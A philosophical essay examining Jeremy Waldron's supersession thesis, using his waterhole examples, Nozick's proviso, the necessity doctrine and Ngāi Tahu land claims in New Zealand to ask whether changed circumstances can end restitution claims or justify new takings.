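# Waldron's supersession thesis as a limit on restitution or a license for new taking

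## Waldron's supersession thesis and the question of new taking

Jeremy Waldron's supersession thesis is that the original owners' claim to recover unjustly taken property can lapse. The taking remains a wrong, but circumstances may change so much that the situation it produced stops being unjust, a process Waldron calls supersession. Waldron, a legal and political philosopher from New Zealand, developed the thesis while thinking about the land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples in his own country, Australia and North America.

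Most writing on the thesis deals with colonised land, but the thesis rests on a broader premise, circumstance-sensitivity, which is the idea that what anyone may justly hold depends on conditions such as scarcity, population and need. This premise applies to honest owners as much as to thieves and their heirs. If a drought or a growing population can strengthen a wrongful holder's claim to land, it might also weaken a rightful holder's. That raises a question about new taking, which means taking a resource, or exclusive control of it, from its present holder without consent. The present holder is whoever has and uses the resource now, however they acquired it.

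### How Waldron states the thesis

Waldron first stated the thesis in a 1992 article, *Superseding Historic Injustice*. Christie, in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*, quotes his definition that an act that counts as an injustice in circumstances C1 may, "so far as its ongoing effect is concerned", become a just situation once circumstances change to C2. *Redressing Historic Injustice* followed in 2002 and reappeared as a chapter two years later. In it, Waldron (2004) begins from Kant's principle that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to enter political society together. They cannot undo the intrusion that made them neighbours, and they should not behave as if it never happened, but they still have to find fair terms for sharing the land.

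*Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron 2004) gives the fullest version of the thesis. Suppose that in 1860 wrongful purchases and seizures leave an indigenous people without resources they have a right to. This situation, S1, is unjust. The deprivation lasts a long time and circumstances change drastically, until in a later situation, S2, everyone has what they are entitled to, judged by the needs, claims and deserts of the people then alive, including the descendants of the dispossessed. S2 is therefore not unjust, even though the takers' descendants still hold the land. Waldron adds that if the descendants of the dispossessed do lack something they are entitled to in S2, anyone can understand and correct that injustice without mentioning 1860.

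Waldron argues that whether a group may claim a resource and exclude others from it depends on circumstances, since where there is plenty for everyone it is reasonable to tell the neighbours to use their own. By circumstances he means scarcity, the extent of people's claims on what there is, technology and attitudes. If circumstances affect which claims are just, they also affect which incursions are unjust, because an incursion is unjust only when it breaks into a holding that others had a duty to respect. An intruder who stays is in effect continuing the incursion from year to year, so whether staying remains unjust must depend on the circumstances of the later years too. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny the first step, which Waldron thinks would commit them to a theory of entitlement on which no change in the world could ever affect who may hold what. He also draws the reverse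 conclusion, that a distribution that was just in 1860 might be unjust in 2003.

Waldron's argument establishes only that supersession is possible. Changes in circumstances may also make the original injustice worse, and Waldron says that nothing makes supersession inevitable. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, likewise reads the argument as showing that unjustly created distributions can become just under certain restricted conditions, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia met them. In the 1992 article, whether an injustice has been superseded depends on which circumstances people take to be morally significant and how those circumstances have changed.

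That leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies the thesis. Christie, who writes as an Indigenous scholar, objects that non-Indigenous philosophers have made these judgments using their own ideas of property, leaving out Indigenous understandings of what ties a people to its land. The objection is more to how philosophers use the thesis than to its logic, but it bears on every application, because the choice of relevant circumstances largely determines whose claim succeeds.

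On Waldron's account, the passage of time alone does not supersede an injustice. He knows of no argument that relies only on the passing of years, even among the legal doctrines that give title to long-standing possessors. Such arguments rest on things that tend to accompany it, like settled expectations or the loss of reliable evidence about who owned what. In the imaginary drought he uses as his model, the waterholes dry up within a single year. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, nevertheless takes the thesis to require a great deal of time, on the ground that families must have lived on land for generations before they acquire a right to it. That is a fair description of colonial cases, where the main changes are in population and attachment, but anyone who makes it a requirement of the thesis will overlook sudden changes like the drought.

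### The view Waldron opposes

The usual opponent here is Robert Nozick, whose entitlement theory appeared in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick holds that a person is entitled to a thing if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it justly transferred it to them, for example by sale or gift. A principle of rectification covers holdings that came about in some other way. On this theory, the history of the title determines who should have a field, regardless of how many people are hungry this year.

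Meyer (2004), in *Historical Injustice and the Right of Return*, states the general view that once we acquire an entitlement, it continues until we transfer it or give it up. Waldron rejects that view, as did David Lyons in a 1977 article on the land claims of Native Americans. Lyons held that property rights themselves, not just how owners may exercise them, are relative to circumstances. Nozick's position is a little softer than the general view because he adds a proviso, adapted from Locke, that limits an owner whose holding leaves others worse off than if nobody had appropriated the thing. But the proviso is an exception for hard cases, whereas Waldron makes sensitivity to circumstances part of what a just holding is.

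The two sides interpret demands to return land to its former owners differently. People who make these demands often want to stop an injustice they regard as ongoing, rather than to be paid for one that ended long ago. They assume that whoever had the right to the land in, say, 1850 would still have it today if the land had never been taken. Waldron attacks this assumption, arguing that if circumstances would have altered a right anyway, it cannot be restored unaltered just because someone violated it.

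A title that lasts whatever happens protects the victim of a theft forever, but it also protects the honest owner against any neighbour who later has a greater need, which is easy to miss in the colonial setting. Someone who gives up the persistence of title to spare the innocent descendants of settlers therefore removes this protection from honest owners too, and needs some other account of how secure their ownership is.

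### Giving the thing back and paying for the wrong

Waldron's thesis concerns whether an injustice continues, not which remedy suits a continuing one. Suppose a court finds that a family still holds a farm wrongly but orders it to pay the former owners, because eviction would be too disruptive. The court has changed the remedy for an injustice that continues. If the injustice had been superseded, the family's possession would no longer be unjust and would need no remedy. Waldron treats compensation for the original act as a separate question, and says the former owners may still deserve it.

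The separation rests on a distinction between restitution and compensation. Restitution is giving back the very thing that someone took. Compensation is payment, or some other benefit, for a wrong or a loss, and it leaves the thing where it is. In Lambrecht's example, if I steal your bicycle and keep it for a month, I owe you the bicycle and the bus fares you paid in the meantime. If I wreck it, restitution is impossible, but I still owe you money and an apology.

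Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, distinguishes compensation, reparation, and restitution. Compensation in the broad sense includes payments by people who did nothing wrong, as when an insurer pays after a flood. Reparation is what a wrongdoer owes to the person injured, and it can include an apology. Anyone who now possesses a thing can make restitution by returning it to whoever has the legitimate right to it. On this basis, Harrison argues that changed circumstances may defeat a claim to restitution but will hardly ever defeat a claim to reparation. People whose lives depend on the land cannot return it without risking death, but they can usually pay into a fund for the former owners, and even the poorest of them can acknowledge the wrong.

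Harrison also accuses Waldron of conflating the two claims. The 1992 article gives some support to this charge, since it almost always refers to reparation and mentions restitution only once. The charge is weaker against the later work, because the 2004 article already sets aside compensation for the initial wrong. The two philosophers are close on substance, and supersession removes the ground for returning what was taken.

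Deciding who can claim compensation generations later is harder. Harrison ties the claim to an injury, and Lambrecht replies that this runs into the non-identity problem: the victims' descendants would mostly not exist if history had gone differently, so it is hard to say that the wrong left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Lambrecht instead bases the claim on a person's having been wronged, whether or not an injury followed. Meyer avoids the problem differently, arguing that the failure to give the parents what others owed them harmed their children from birth. The same reasoning applies to each later generation, though with less force as later generations become responsible for how their own lives go. Under either approach, some debts would remain after the claim to the land itself had lapsed.

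### Four effects of changed circumstances

A change of circumstances might affect a holding in any of four ways, and it is easy to argue for one but conclude another.

- It might end a claim to return. The dispossessed lose their ground for demanding the thing back. Nothing changes hands.
- It might oblige a holder to share. The holder stays and goes on using the resource, but may no longer keep everyone else out.
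- It might permit a transfer with compensation, as when a state compels a landowner to sell at a fair price so that it can build a railway. The holder loses the thing and keeps its value.
- It might permit displacement without compensation, in which case the holder loses both.

One of Harrison's cases illustrates the difference between sharing and displacement most clearly. Three groups of explorers crash on a planet, and each claims a bundle of resources large enough for itself alone. Much later, a natural disaster destroys one group's bundle, and only one of the other groups is near enough to reach. Harrison concludes that the stricken group may take enough of its neighbours' resources to survive, without their consent, and that the neighbours would act unjustly if they tried to prevent it. The neighbours, who have wronged nobody, drop from flourishing to bare subsistence, but they survive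 and stay where they are. Harrison's reasoning would not cover newcomers who needed the whole bundle, or who wanted it because they could make better use of it, since the reasoning depends on one group's survival being at stake while the other's is not.

Waldron's conclusion concerns only the ending of a claim to return, and where it applies, the existing possessor stays in place. If anything, he favors protecting settled arrangements. In Waldron (2003), *Indigeneity? First Peoples and Last Occupancy*, he discusses a principle of prior occupancy, under which newcomers should not disturb the order they find. The colonists violated it when they disturbed Māori arrangements in 1840, and he argues that it is now an obstacle to remedies that would disrupt the New Zealand of 2002. A new taking today would violate the principle just as the colonists' actions did.

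A would-be taker could not appeal to supersession itself, because until the taking happens there is no past injustice for circumstances to supersede. Waldron insists that if an action is unjust now, people should not do it and others should stop it, whatever the situation may look like in a century. The taker therefore has to show that the taking is just when it occurs. The only part of Waldron's argument that could help is the premise that rights to hold things vary with circumstances, and that premise is not enough. Even if a holder's right has weakened, it takes a further argument to show that a particular other party has gained a right to the resource, and another to show that this party may use force to get it or may leave the holder with nothing.

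Waldron's premise is that the justice of a holding depends on conditions such as scarcity, population and need, so a claim to the return of something taken can lapse when those conditions change. The question is whether the same premise can also support a duty to share, a compulsory transfer with compensation, or displacement without compensation. This question now applies to humanity's own holdings because some philosophers expect digital minds, meaning minds run on computer hardware whose interests may matter morally, to become very numerous and to gain far more than humans do from the same resources. Their arrival would change all three conditions together.

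## Waterholes in a drought and the duty of a rightful holder to share

Waldron develops the thesis by imagining a plain where several groups, labelled E, F, G and so on, have each taken a waterhole. Everyone knows that there are enough for all the groups. As long as that is true, the Gs can use theirs without asking permission, and if the Fs come by for a casual drink, the Gs can reasonably tell them to use their own. Waldron then describes three scenarios in which the water fails.

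### The honest holder, the raiders and the stranded children

One year, every waterhole in the east of the plain dries up except G's. The Gs acquired theirs fairly and did nothing to cause the drought, but Waldron concludes that they no longer have the right to keep the Fs out. They may also have to stop treating the water as theirs to use freely and draw up a rationing scheme that meets the needs of everyone in the east.

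In the waterhole case, an innocent holder loses the right to exclude others even though nobody has done anything wrong. There has been no theft, so there is nothing to give back and no old injustice that could lapse. The case is easy to overlook because Waldron uses it as a step towards the colonial ones, but it answers part of the question about new taking, because it shows that a change in circumstances can reduce what an honest owner is entitled to.

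The Gs' loss is fairly narrow, though. They go on drinking, they stay where they are, and in Waldron's telling they draw up the rationing scheme. The Fs have nowhere else to drink, which gives them a claim on the Gs. On Waldron's sketch map, E's waterhole in the west still works, so the Gs could presumably still send home any Es who came by.

The next story also starts in a time of plenty. Purely out of greed, the Fs force the Gs to share G's waterhole, while refusing to let the Gs near F's. That is plainly unjust. Then the same drought comes, and the only working waterhole in the east is the one the Fs have forced their way into. If they had stayed at home, they would now be entitled to come and share it. Waldron concludes that their drinking there is no longer unjust and is now part of what justice requires, which is the simplest form of supersession.

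The raiders' new right is no greater than the right that honest refugees would have had. The same thirst that entitles them to stay would have entitled them to arrive. This suggests that a rough test for any claim that changed needs have superseded an old wrong is whether people with the same needs, in the same place, who had done no wrong could now demand the same thing. If they could not, the change has not legitimised anything. Anyone who lets the raiders stay for this reason must also accept that the honest Gs would have had to admit honest Fs.

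In both of these stories the weather alone causes the need, but in the last one the raid is also a cause. The Fs invade and settle beside G's waterhole. Had they stayed near their own, they might have been able to move to E's waterhole, or to others further west, once theirs dried up. They cannot reach those from G's waterhole, so the drought leaves them stuck, partly through their own doing. Waldron holds that the Gs must share even so, at least until the Fs can practicably move somewhere else.

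Waldron grants for the sake of argument that the Fs have forfeited any claim by what they did, and asks about their infant children, many of whom would die on the trek west. The children are beside G's waterhole only because of the raid, but the raid does not make them any less deserving. He concludes that the changes that supersede an injustice can include ones the injustice itself caused, often called "facts on the ground". Waldron's infants are innocent even though the raid is recent, whereas Harrison makes the claimants innocent by letting at least a few generations pass between the wrongful taking and the disaster, so that nobody then alive has a direct connection to the people who did it.

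The argument works better for the children than for their parents. Once Waldron grants that what the raiders deserve might count against them, he has shown only that the infants have a claim to water and to whatever it takes to keep someone alive to look after them. Waldron himself holds that the Gs must share with the wicked Fs too, because the wrongness of the raid and the division of the water are separate questions. Someone who thinks that people's shares should depend on how they have behaved will reject that separation, and the story gives them no reason to accept it. The story also illustrates the moral hazard, the incentive to do wrong when the wrongdoer may later benefit, since raiders improve their position by bringing their families.

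### From just acquisition to unjust incursion

The second story follows from the first if, as Waldron argues, circumstances that affect who may hold something also affect which intrusions are unjust. Going to G's waterhole wrongs the Gs when water is plentiful but not during the drought. The continued presence of the raiders who never left must likewise be judged anew as conditions change.

One objection is that circumstances matter only at the moment of acquisition, so if there was enough for others when the Gs first claimed their waterhole, their title is good for ever. Waldron avoids this objection by referring to the circumstances in which people acquire holdings and withhold them from others, since withholding continues after acquisition. The fixed-title view is consistent, but few people will want to hold it, since its defenders have to tell the Fs that they must die next to a working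 waterhole because there was plenty of water in their grandparents' day.

Another response is to keep the right fixed and let only the remedy vary. On this view, the waterhole still belongs entirely to G, and the Fs wrong the Gs with every drink, but it would be monstrous to order them off. Waldron says in a footnote that he wants to insist on the difference between rights and remedies specifically against people who use it to hold property rights constant while everything else changes. The case in which the Fs come blamelessly, to save their lives in a real drought, suggests he is right. If only the remedy varied, they would be committing an injustice that the Gs were merely unable to do anything about. It seems more accurate to say that the Fs are doing nothing wrong.

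A third possibility is that the Gs keep their full right but the emergency overrides it. This is harder to dismiss because it gives the same result during the drought and differs only on whether the Fs owe something afterwards.

None of this establishes which circumstances matter. Waldron's waterhole examples rely on thirst, which would have some weight under almost any theory of justice.

### Counting the litres

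Suppose there are 40 Gs and 60 Fs, a person needs 3 litres of water a day to survive, and G's waterhole gives 400 litres a day. Before the drought, each G had 10 litres a day and used most of it for washing and for their goats. During the drought, all 100 people depend on the waterhole. Keeping them alive takes 300 litres a day, which leaves 100 litres.

| How the water from G's waterhole is shared out | The 60 Fs | The 40 Gs |
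|---|---|---|
| Before the drought | nothing | 400 litres (10 each) |
| The Fs get enough to survive, and the Gs keep the rest | 180 litres (3 each) | 220 litres (5.5 each) |
| Everyone gets the same ration | 240 litres (4 each) | 160 litres (4 each) |

Both rations fit Waldron's description, because both meet everyone's needs. They differ over 60 litres a day. The drought story does not settle whether the Gs should get those 60 litres on the grounds that the waterhole was fairly theirs.

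The number of claimants matters a good deal. If the Gs keep whatever the Fs do not need, each additional F leaves them with 3 litres less. Once there are 93 Fs, the Gs have only enough to survive, although they have wronged nobody and their waterhole gives as much water as before. With a 94th, there is no longer enough for everyone to survive.

Waldron assumes that some ration would meet everyone's needs, so his reasoning does not cover a worse shortage. Suppose the waterhole gave only 120 litres a day, enough to keep just the 40 Gs alive. If all 100 people shared it equally, they would get 1.2 litres each and die. Harrison's case of the stranded explorers has the same limit, since the neighbours have to survive too. By survival he means that the members of the group stay alive. He leaves open what justice demands when a people would lose its tie to a particular place, which for some Indigenous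 groups is part of who they are. If the waterhole were sacred to the Gs, letting strangers camp beside it might harm them in a way that can't be measured in litres of water.

In a different version of the story, the drought spares F's waterhole, which gives 180 litres a day, so every F has enough to drink. The Fs are excellent farmers, and with 200 litres a day from G's waterhole they could grow far more food than the Gs get from their goats. They ask for the water, and the Gs refuse.

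The Gs can answer, as they did in the years of plenty, that the Fs have their own waterhole. That was no longer true in the drought, but it is true here. The Gs may be stingy or may be wasting water that others would put to good use, but no one will die if they keep it, so Waldron's reason for making them share does not apply. For the same reason, if the Fs had seized those 200 litres in a raid, their good harvests would not make the seizure just.

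To get the water, the Fs would need another premise, such as the better-use argument that those who would use a resource more productively, or gain more from it, may take it from its holder. An egalitarian might object instead that the Gs have 10 litres each while the Fs have 3, and that pooling all 580 litres would give everybody 5.8. Waldron's premise is compatible with both positions, since people who hold them also think that circumstances matter, but it supports neither. Anyone who cites the drought in favour of the farmers is using agreement about water for thirsty people to justify a claim to water for crops.

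### Nozick's desert

Nozick (1974), the philosopher best known for defending historical titles, says in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* that a person may not appropriate the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. He also may not charge whatever he likes if he fairly owns one waterhole among many and all the others happen to dry up. Nozick admits that the drought is not the owner's fault but still thinks it limits the owner's property rights. Similarly, someone who owns the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked castaway off it as a trespasser.

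Nozick derives the duty to share from his proviso against leaving others worse off, which still applies after the acquisition. Each title carries what he calls a "historical shadow" of the proviso, so nobody may buy all the world's drinkable water from its separate owners, just as nobody could have claimed it all at the start. A drought can produce the same monopoly by accident. If nobody had ever claimed G's waterhole, the Fs could drink from it today, so a title that stops them leaves them worse off.

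Nozick derives this limit from the theory of property itself. The owner's title never included a right to use the waterhole in a way that left others below the baseline. He therefore denies that the catastrophe overrides a full right, since an overridden right would leave a trace and he finds none here. Both he and Waldron think the drought affects the extent of the Gs' right, and neither describes it as a full right that something else outweighs.

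Nozick and Waldron disagree about why the Fs have a claim. Nozick adds in a note that the situation would be different if the owner's waterhole had survived because of special precautions he took. Suppose the Gs had spent years deepening theirs while the Fs did nothing. Without that work G's waterhole would be dry too, so the Fs cannot complain that G's ownership has deprived them of water. Similarly, Nozick says that a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms has not taken anything from patients, however badly they need it, since they could have got the same chemicals. Waldron bases the claim on need, and it is hard to see how the Gs' digging could cancel a claim of that kind, although he does allow desert some place in justice. The digging might entitle the Gs to a better ration. Nozick's rule therefore gives a holder who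 made or rescued a resource much more protection against having to share it than Waldron's does.

Nozick also gives a holder more protection against everyone who is merely worse off. His baseline is so low relative to what a society with private property can produce that he expects the proviso to come up only in catastrophes, and he believes a free market will never actually violate it. The farming Fs would get nothing under his proviso. Even the thirsty Fs might have to pay, because the proviso forbids an owner to charge whatever he likes but doesn't require him to give the water away.

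### Necessity and the question of payment

The legal doctrine of necessity covers similar emergencies. It can excuse people who use someone else's property without consent to avoid a serious loss. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), a well-known Minnesota Supreme Court case, a ship had finished unloading at a dock when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The captain could not get a tug, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they frayed. The waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock. The court held that the shipowner had to pay for the damage to the dock, even though staying put was good seamanship.

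This fits the idea of an overridden right better than it fits Waldron or Nozick. The crew acted as a careful crew should, and the company still had to pay, which suggests that the dock owner's right persisted throughout. If the Gs' right does not extend to the 180 litres that the Fs need, it is less clear what the Fs would be paying for.

Harrison's distinction between reparation and compensation resolves some of the difficulty. People who take their neighbours' resources to stay alive do no wrong, so they owe no reparation, much as a driver who obeys the traffic laws owes nothing to a jaywalker who runs out in front of him. The shipowner is also blameless but could still owe compensation.

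Whether the thirsty Fs also owe payment probably depends on details that Waldron leaves out. The storm left the dock owner with a broken dock, while a waterhole refills. The crew were trying to save the ship, and a company that still has its ship can usually afford some repairs, but the Fs may have nothing. It seems fair to ask the Fs to pay if the Gs dug the well, or to help with the upkeep while they are there, but a price they cannot afford would still keep them from the water.

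Alejandra Mancilla, a philosopher who works on global poverty, defends a right of necessity that goes back to medieval and early modern writers. The review *Can the Right of Necessity Be Both Personal and Political?* quotes her definition, under which people whose basic right to subsistence is not met may "take, use and/or occupy" what they need to preserve themselves, or the means of getting it. Van Duffel, reviewing her 2016 book *The Right of Necessity*, introduces the idea with a hiker who is lost in a storm and running out of water. The hiker could break into a locked cabin that probably has supplies inside. Mancilla means the right to cover the chronically poor as well as people in sudden danger, so the need that justifies the taking may last for years.

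She requires a claimant to meet three conditions. The need must be basic, the taking must not violate other, equally important moral interests, and the taking must be a last resort. The thirsty Fs meet all three. The farming Fs fail the first, because their need for the extra water is not basic. If the waterhole gave only 120 litres, the thirsty Fs would fail the second, because they would be saving their own lives at the expense of the Gs'. Fs who could still walk to E's waterhole fail the third, because they have another option.

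### How much of the old title survives

The hiker may shelter in the cabin and eat what is there, but does not come to own it. Julio Montero, a political philosopher at the University of Buenos Aires, makes the same point about people who took a resource unjustly and now depend on it. He argues that need may entitle the Fs to use G's water without making any of it theirs. They may owe the Gs compensation, and they may have to move if they become able to meet their needs elsewhere. Lambrecht notes that Montero would confine supersession to people who fall below the minimum that justice requires. If that minimum is 3 litres a day, the Fs can claim only 180 litres, and G keeps its title to the other 220.

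In work for a University of Graz research project, Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore draw two distinctions. Partial supersession removes some of the original owner's claims, while full supersession removes them all. Dormant supersession lasts only as long as the changed circumstances do, whereas final supersession is permanent. Under partial supersession, the Gs would have to admit the Fs, but the Gs' old title could still affect the terms, so they might get the larger ration or run the scheme. If the supersession is also dormant, the Fs have to leave when a new waterhole opens. It could become final if both groups lived beside the water for generations and grew so attached to the place that expelling anyone would be wrong.

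Waldron allowed for something like dormancy when he said that the Gs must share with the stranded Fs until the Fs can move. Dormancy matters at least as much to an honest holder as to the victim of a raid. If the Gs' right to exclude is only dormant during the drought, they recover it when the rain returns, and they have lost only some water. But the longer the drought lasts, the more the Fs look like residents rather than guests. If a holder shares willingly for fifty years, the arrangement may become permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

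Patton thinks the argument has more limited consequences for the rights of colonised Indigenous peoples than people usually suppose. The waterhole stories support this. In them, the Fs' own supply fails completely, no alternative is within reach, there is enough water for everyone if they ration it, and nobody would dispute the need. Few real disputes over land have all of these features. Where one is missing, anyone who claims that an old wrong has lapsed needs an argument that Waldron's model does not contain.

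Waldron accepted part of this criticism in a 2022 reply. He agreed with Meyer and Waligore that supersession is a matter of degree, and described the waterholes as an example from one end of the spectrum. But he did not accept that the newcomers' past wrongdoing, or someone else's original ownership of the resource, must always weaken the newcomers' rights, even after something like full supersession.

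In the example, the discount amounts to the disputed 60 litres. Suppose blameless refugees would each get the equal ration of 4 litres. A discount for past wrongdoing would cut the raiders' ration to 3 litres, and their children's too if it applied to the whole group. Waldron's resistance to the discount is convincing for the children, who had no part in the raid. The Gs can still ask the adults to compensate them for the raid, and the compensation need not be drinking water.

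A discount for original ownership is different because it does not penalise anyone and would apply to refugees as much as to raiders. An honest holder also has the most at stake in this part of the dispute. If having been the owner always counts for something, the Gs can expect to keep more than an equal share, perhaps as much as the full 220 litres. If it counts for nothing once the drought begins, they have the same claim as the newcomers and get 160 litres.

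Waldron denies only that such a discount is automatic, so he could still allow one in a particular case, but his general outlook suggests the equal ration. He describes himself as sceptical that it matters morally who was where first, and he says that people who find themselves side by side should share the resources around them "as though they were a new community". That duty is much more demanding than a duty not to let the Fs die of thirst, and it does not follow from the drought, since everyone survives on either ration.

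## Māori land in New Zealand and the lapse of claims to return

Waldron's family settled in New Zealand four generations ago. His ancestors worked in the dry hill country of the South Island as farm labourers, rabbit hunters and gold prospectors, and later grew apricots and peaches there. He still regards the land as his. He says he is sure that being a settler's descendant has something to do with his scepticism about the importance of who was where first.

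### How the Crown acquired the South Island

In 1840 Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. As Waldron summarises it, the chiefs ceded sovereignty and a right of pre-emption, which gave the Crown the first right to buy any land they sold. In return the Crown promised to protect their property, authority and way of life. The Crown then acquired about 34 million acres of the South Island, more than half the land in the country, from the Ngāi Tahu tribe. It paid just over £14,750, or about a tenth of a penny an acre. Ngāi Tahu kept about 35,000 acres.

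The Waitangi Tribunal, which the New Zealand government set up in 1975 to investigate Māori grievances, found that the Crown had acted unconscionably and repeatedly broken the Treaty. Its findings cast doubt even on the leases of the big sheep stations where Waldron's great-grandfather had worked. Waldron has become sceptical of the Tribunal's process and the settlements it has reached, but he accepts that the country's early history was unjust.

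There was no war in the South Island, unlike in the North, and on paper the Crown bought the land. If Ngāi Tahu had freely agreed to sell, they would have no claim to its return, so the injustice depends on how the Crown got their agreement. The sale is hard to regard as voluntary, because the Crown paid very little and left Ngāi Tahu almost none of the property it had promised to protect.

### Twenty times as many people

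Waldron estimates that New Zealand's population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840. It includes Māori, Pākehā (people of European descent) and many people of mixed ancestry. The resources have changed too. Sheep now graze hill country that nobody could farm in 1840, and most New Zealanders, including Māori, live in cities that did not exist then. Waldron finds it incredible that justice could still require anything like what it required when Europeans first arrived.

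Some nineteenth-century colonies failed, and the colonists went home or tried somewhere else. Waldron thinks there may have been a time when people could reasonably have expected New Zealand's settlers to do the same. That expectation is no longer reasonable, because Britain is on the other side of the world and has made clear that it would not take millions of New Zealanders back. This is the waterhole argument on a larger scale, since large numbers of people need the land around them and have nowhere else to go. Harrison quotes Waldron's 1992 conclusion that giving the original owners exclusive rights today would leave many people hungry or poor who might otherwise live decently.

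This is a very strong reason against expelling anyone, but a weaker one against returning titles, because a change of owner need not make anybody leave or stop growing food. The figure of twenty also overstates the scarcity. The farming methods that helped the population grow also let each acre feed more people, so a New Zealander today has more than a twentieth of what a person had in 1840. Much of the South Island is also mountain, where almost nobody lives or makes a living. The dependence argument covers only the land that people depend on, and Waldron does not try to establish how much of the 34 million acres that includes.

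### How attachment fades and grows

Waldron has a separate argument about attachment. He quotes David Hume's remark that people grow fond of what they have long enjoyed and can easily live without what they never had. He also draws on the legal scholar Margaret Radin, who argues that some possessions become almost part of a person, and that this should affect how we settle disputes over them. After several generations, a settler family will have built its life around its farm, while the family that lost the land must have found another way to live and put its efforts and feelings into that. When one attachment grows and the other declines, the claim to return may lapse even if there is plenty of land for everyone.

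Waldron argues that attachment to stolen land should count for something, because attachment is supposed to strengthen a first occupant's claim and could not do so unless it had some moral weight of its own. That seems right, but it does not establish how much a later occupant's attachment counts. The settlers formed their attachment at the expense of Māori, whereas a first occupant's attachment, as Waldron himself points out, comes at nobody else's expense.

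The taker is also partly responsible for the fading of the owners' attachment, because people cannot keep building their lives around land the taker keeps them off. Waldron admits that his conclusion may seem harsh, but he thinks we cannot pretend that a lost resource is still central to its owner's life when it isn't. He also thinks that longing for the land, or organising one's life around a campaign to recover it, is not the same kind of attachment as living on it and using it.

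The original attachment to some land may not fade at all. In *Against Supersession*, Sanderson (2011) denies that a people's relationship with a place erodes to nothing because other people have divided it into plots and bought them. Sanderson, a legal scholar and member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, writes mainly about North America, where many Indigenous languages have almost no way to express the idea of selling land. But Sanderson also quotes a concession from Waldron's 1992 article that applies equally to New Zealand. Waldron wrote that religions and cultural traditions are resilient, and that a claim that lost lands remain sacred may be "as credible a hundred years on" as it was at first.

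The argument from fading attachment is therefore strong for a field its owners valued as a source of food or income, but weak for a burial ground or a sacred mountain. Where the old attachment survives and newer occupants have formed their own, neither cancels the other, which seems to support sharing the place more than ending either side's claim.

Attachment also depends partly on what people have reason to count on. Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, argues that Waldron gives too little attention to legitimate expectations, which citizens form over time and state institutions confirm. A family that buys a farm with a registered title, for example, has relied on the state's confirmation of that title. Loewe thinks such expectations strengthen the supersession thesis, and they probably do help the case of today's farmers. But Ngāi Tahu also had expectations,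 which rested on a treaty with the Crown. If it is wrong to defeat expectations that a state has encouraged, the Crown was wrong to defeat Ngāi Tahu's.

### The principle of established order

Dependence and attachment both favour whoever is on the land. Today that is mostly the settlers' descendants and other later arrivals. In 1840 it was Ngāi Tahu, who lived off the land, had nowhere else to go and had been attached to it for generations. If dependence and attachment are reasons to protect a sheep farmer now, they were also reasons not to dispossess the tribe.

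In his lecture on indigeneity, printed in the New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law, Waldron distinguishes two principles that people often confuse. One is the principle of first occupancy, under which the first people to take possession of a place acquire special rights over it because they displaced nobody. This principle is difficult to apply in New Zealand, where tribes had fought one another and taken each other's land long before Europeans came. Waldron argues that treating Māori as a single people does not solve this problem, because the principle protects only holdings that began without dispossessing anyone.

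The principle of prior occupancy, which Waldron also calls the principle of established order, protects existing arrangements however they came about. In India, for example, it would have protected the complicated mixture of titles and conquests that the British found when they arrived. People who hold land under such an order do not have to prove that their ancestors acquired it justly.

The principle forbade the original taking and now counts against disruptive remedies, but it is hard to say when it began to protect the settlers. It cannot have protected them from the day after they arrived, because that would reward the disturbance it forbids, and Waldron thinks people should immediately do everything possible to reverse a recent injustice. Yet it must begin at some point if it is to protect their great-grandchildren. So an arrangement must become established gradually, as people make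 their lives within it. But then the principle seems to rest on the dependence and attachment that Waldron has already described, and to add little to them except a general caution against disruption.

The protection that caution gives also depends on the remedy, since charging a company rent for a forest would not be very disruptive, unlike evicting the population of Christchurch.

### Occupancy rights and the wrong of removal

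Anna Stilz, a political theorist, gives a more exact account of what is wrong with removing people from their land. In a 2013 article, she notes that most of our plans are "located life plans", which depend on our being in a certain place, near particular people, jobs, churches and landscapes. On her account, a person has a right to occupy a territory if they live there or used to, living there is fundamental to their relationships, goals and pursuits, and they formed their connection to the place through no fault of their own.

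Ngāi Tahu met all three conditions in 1840. Settlers who knowingly moved onto wrongfully acquired land would have failed the condition about fault, but their children, who did not choose where to be born, would have met it. Occupancy rights therefore build up person by person, which helps with the problem of the time in between because there is no need to find a year in which the whole colony became legitimate. The account also covers former residents, so people displaced by the settlers have a right to return for as long as their lives remain bound up with the place. For some decades, the displaced and the settlers' children could both have rights to live in the same valley and would have to find a way to share it.

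An occupancy right, the right to go on living in a place and using it, is narrower than ownership. A tenant on a sheep station can have one, but a shareholder in London who has never seen the station does not. In one way, though, it protects people more strongly than a property right. A state that compulsorily buys someone's spare field can replace what the owner has lost, but it cannot pay a whole community to move and thereby give its members back the lives they had there. On Stilz's view, paying people does not by itself make it acceptable to remove them, which counts against a compulsory transfer with compensation whenever it would force people out of their homes.

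Defenders of Māori claims can argue for the return of land that nobody lives on or has built a life around, because neither Stilz's account nor Waldron's argument about attachment gives current holders much support for keeping it.

### Which rights could go back

Waldron objects to demands that land revert to its original owners, who would then set the terms on which everyone else continued to use it. Kerstin Reibold, a philosopher who works on Indigenous land rights, accepts his premises but reaches a result close to the one he rejects. She points out that ownership is a bundle of separate rights to use the land, control what others do with it, benefit from its income and value, and have access to it. Changed circumstances might defeat some of these rights without affecting the others.

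Reibold therefore considers each right separately. If returning it would neither leave anyone unable to meet their basic needs nor destroy an attachment central to someone's life, the original owners still have it. The results vary a great deal with the kind of land.

| Land | What the present holders keep | What goes back to the original owners |
|---|---|---|
| Undeveloped land | Nothing | Full ownership |
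| Land under people's homes | The right to live there | Rent, where the residents can afford it |
| A family farm | The right to live on it and work it | A share of the profits, and full ownership if the family gives up farming |
| Land owned by a large company | Usually nothing, except perhaps payment for improvements | Full ownership |

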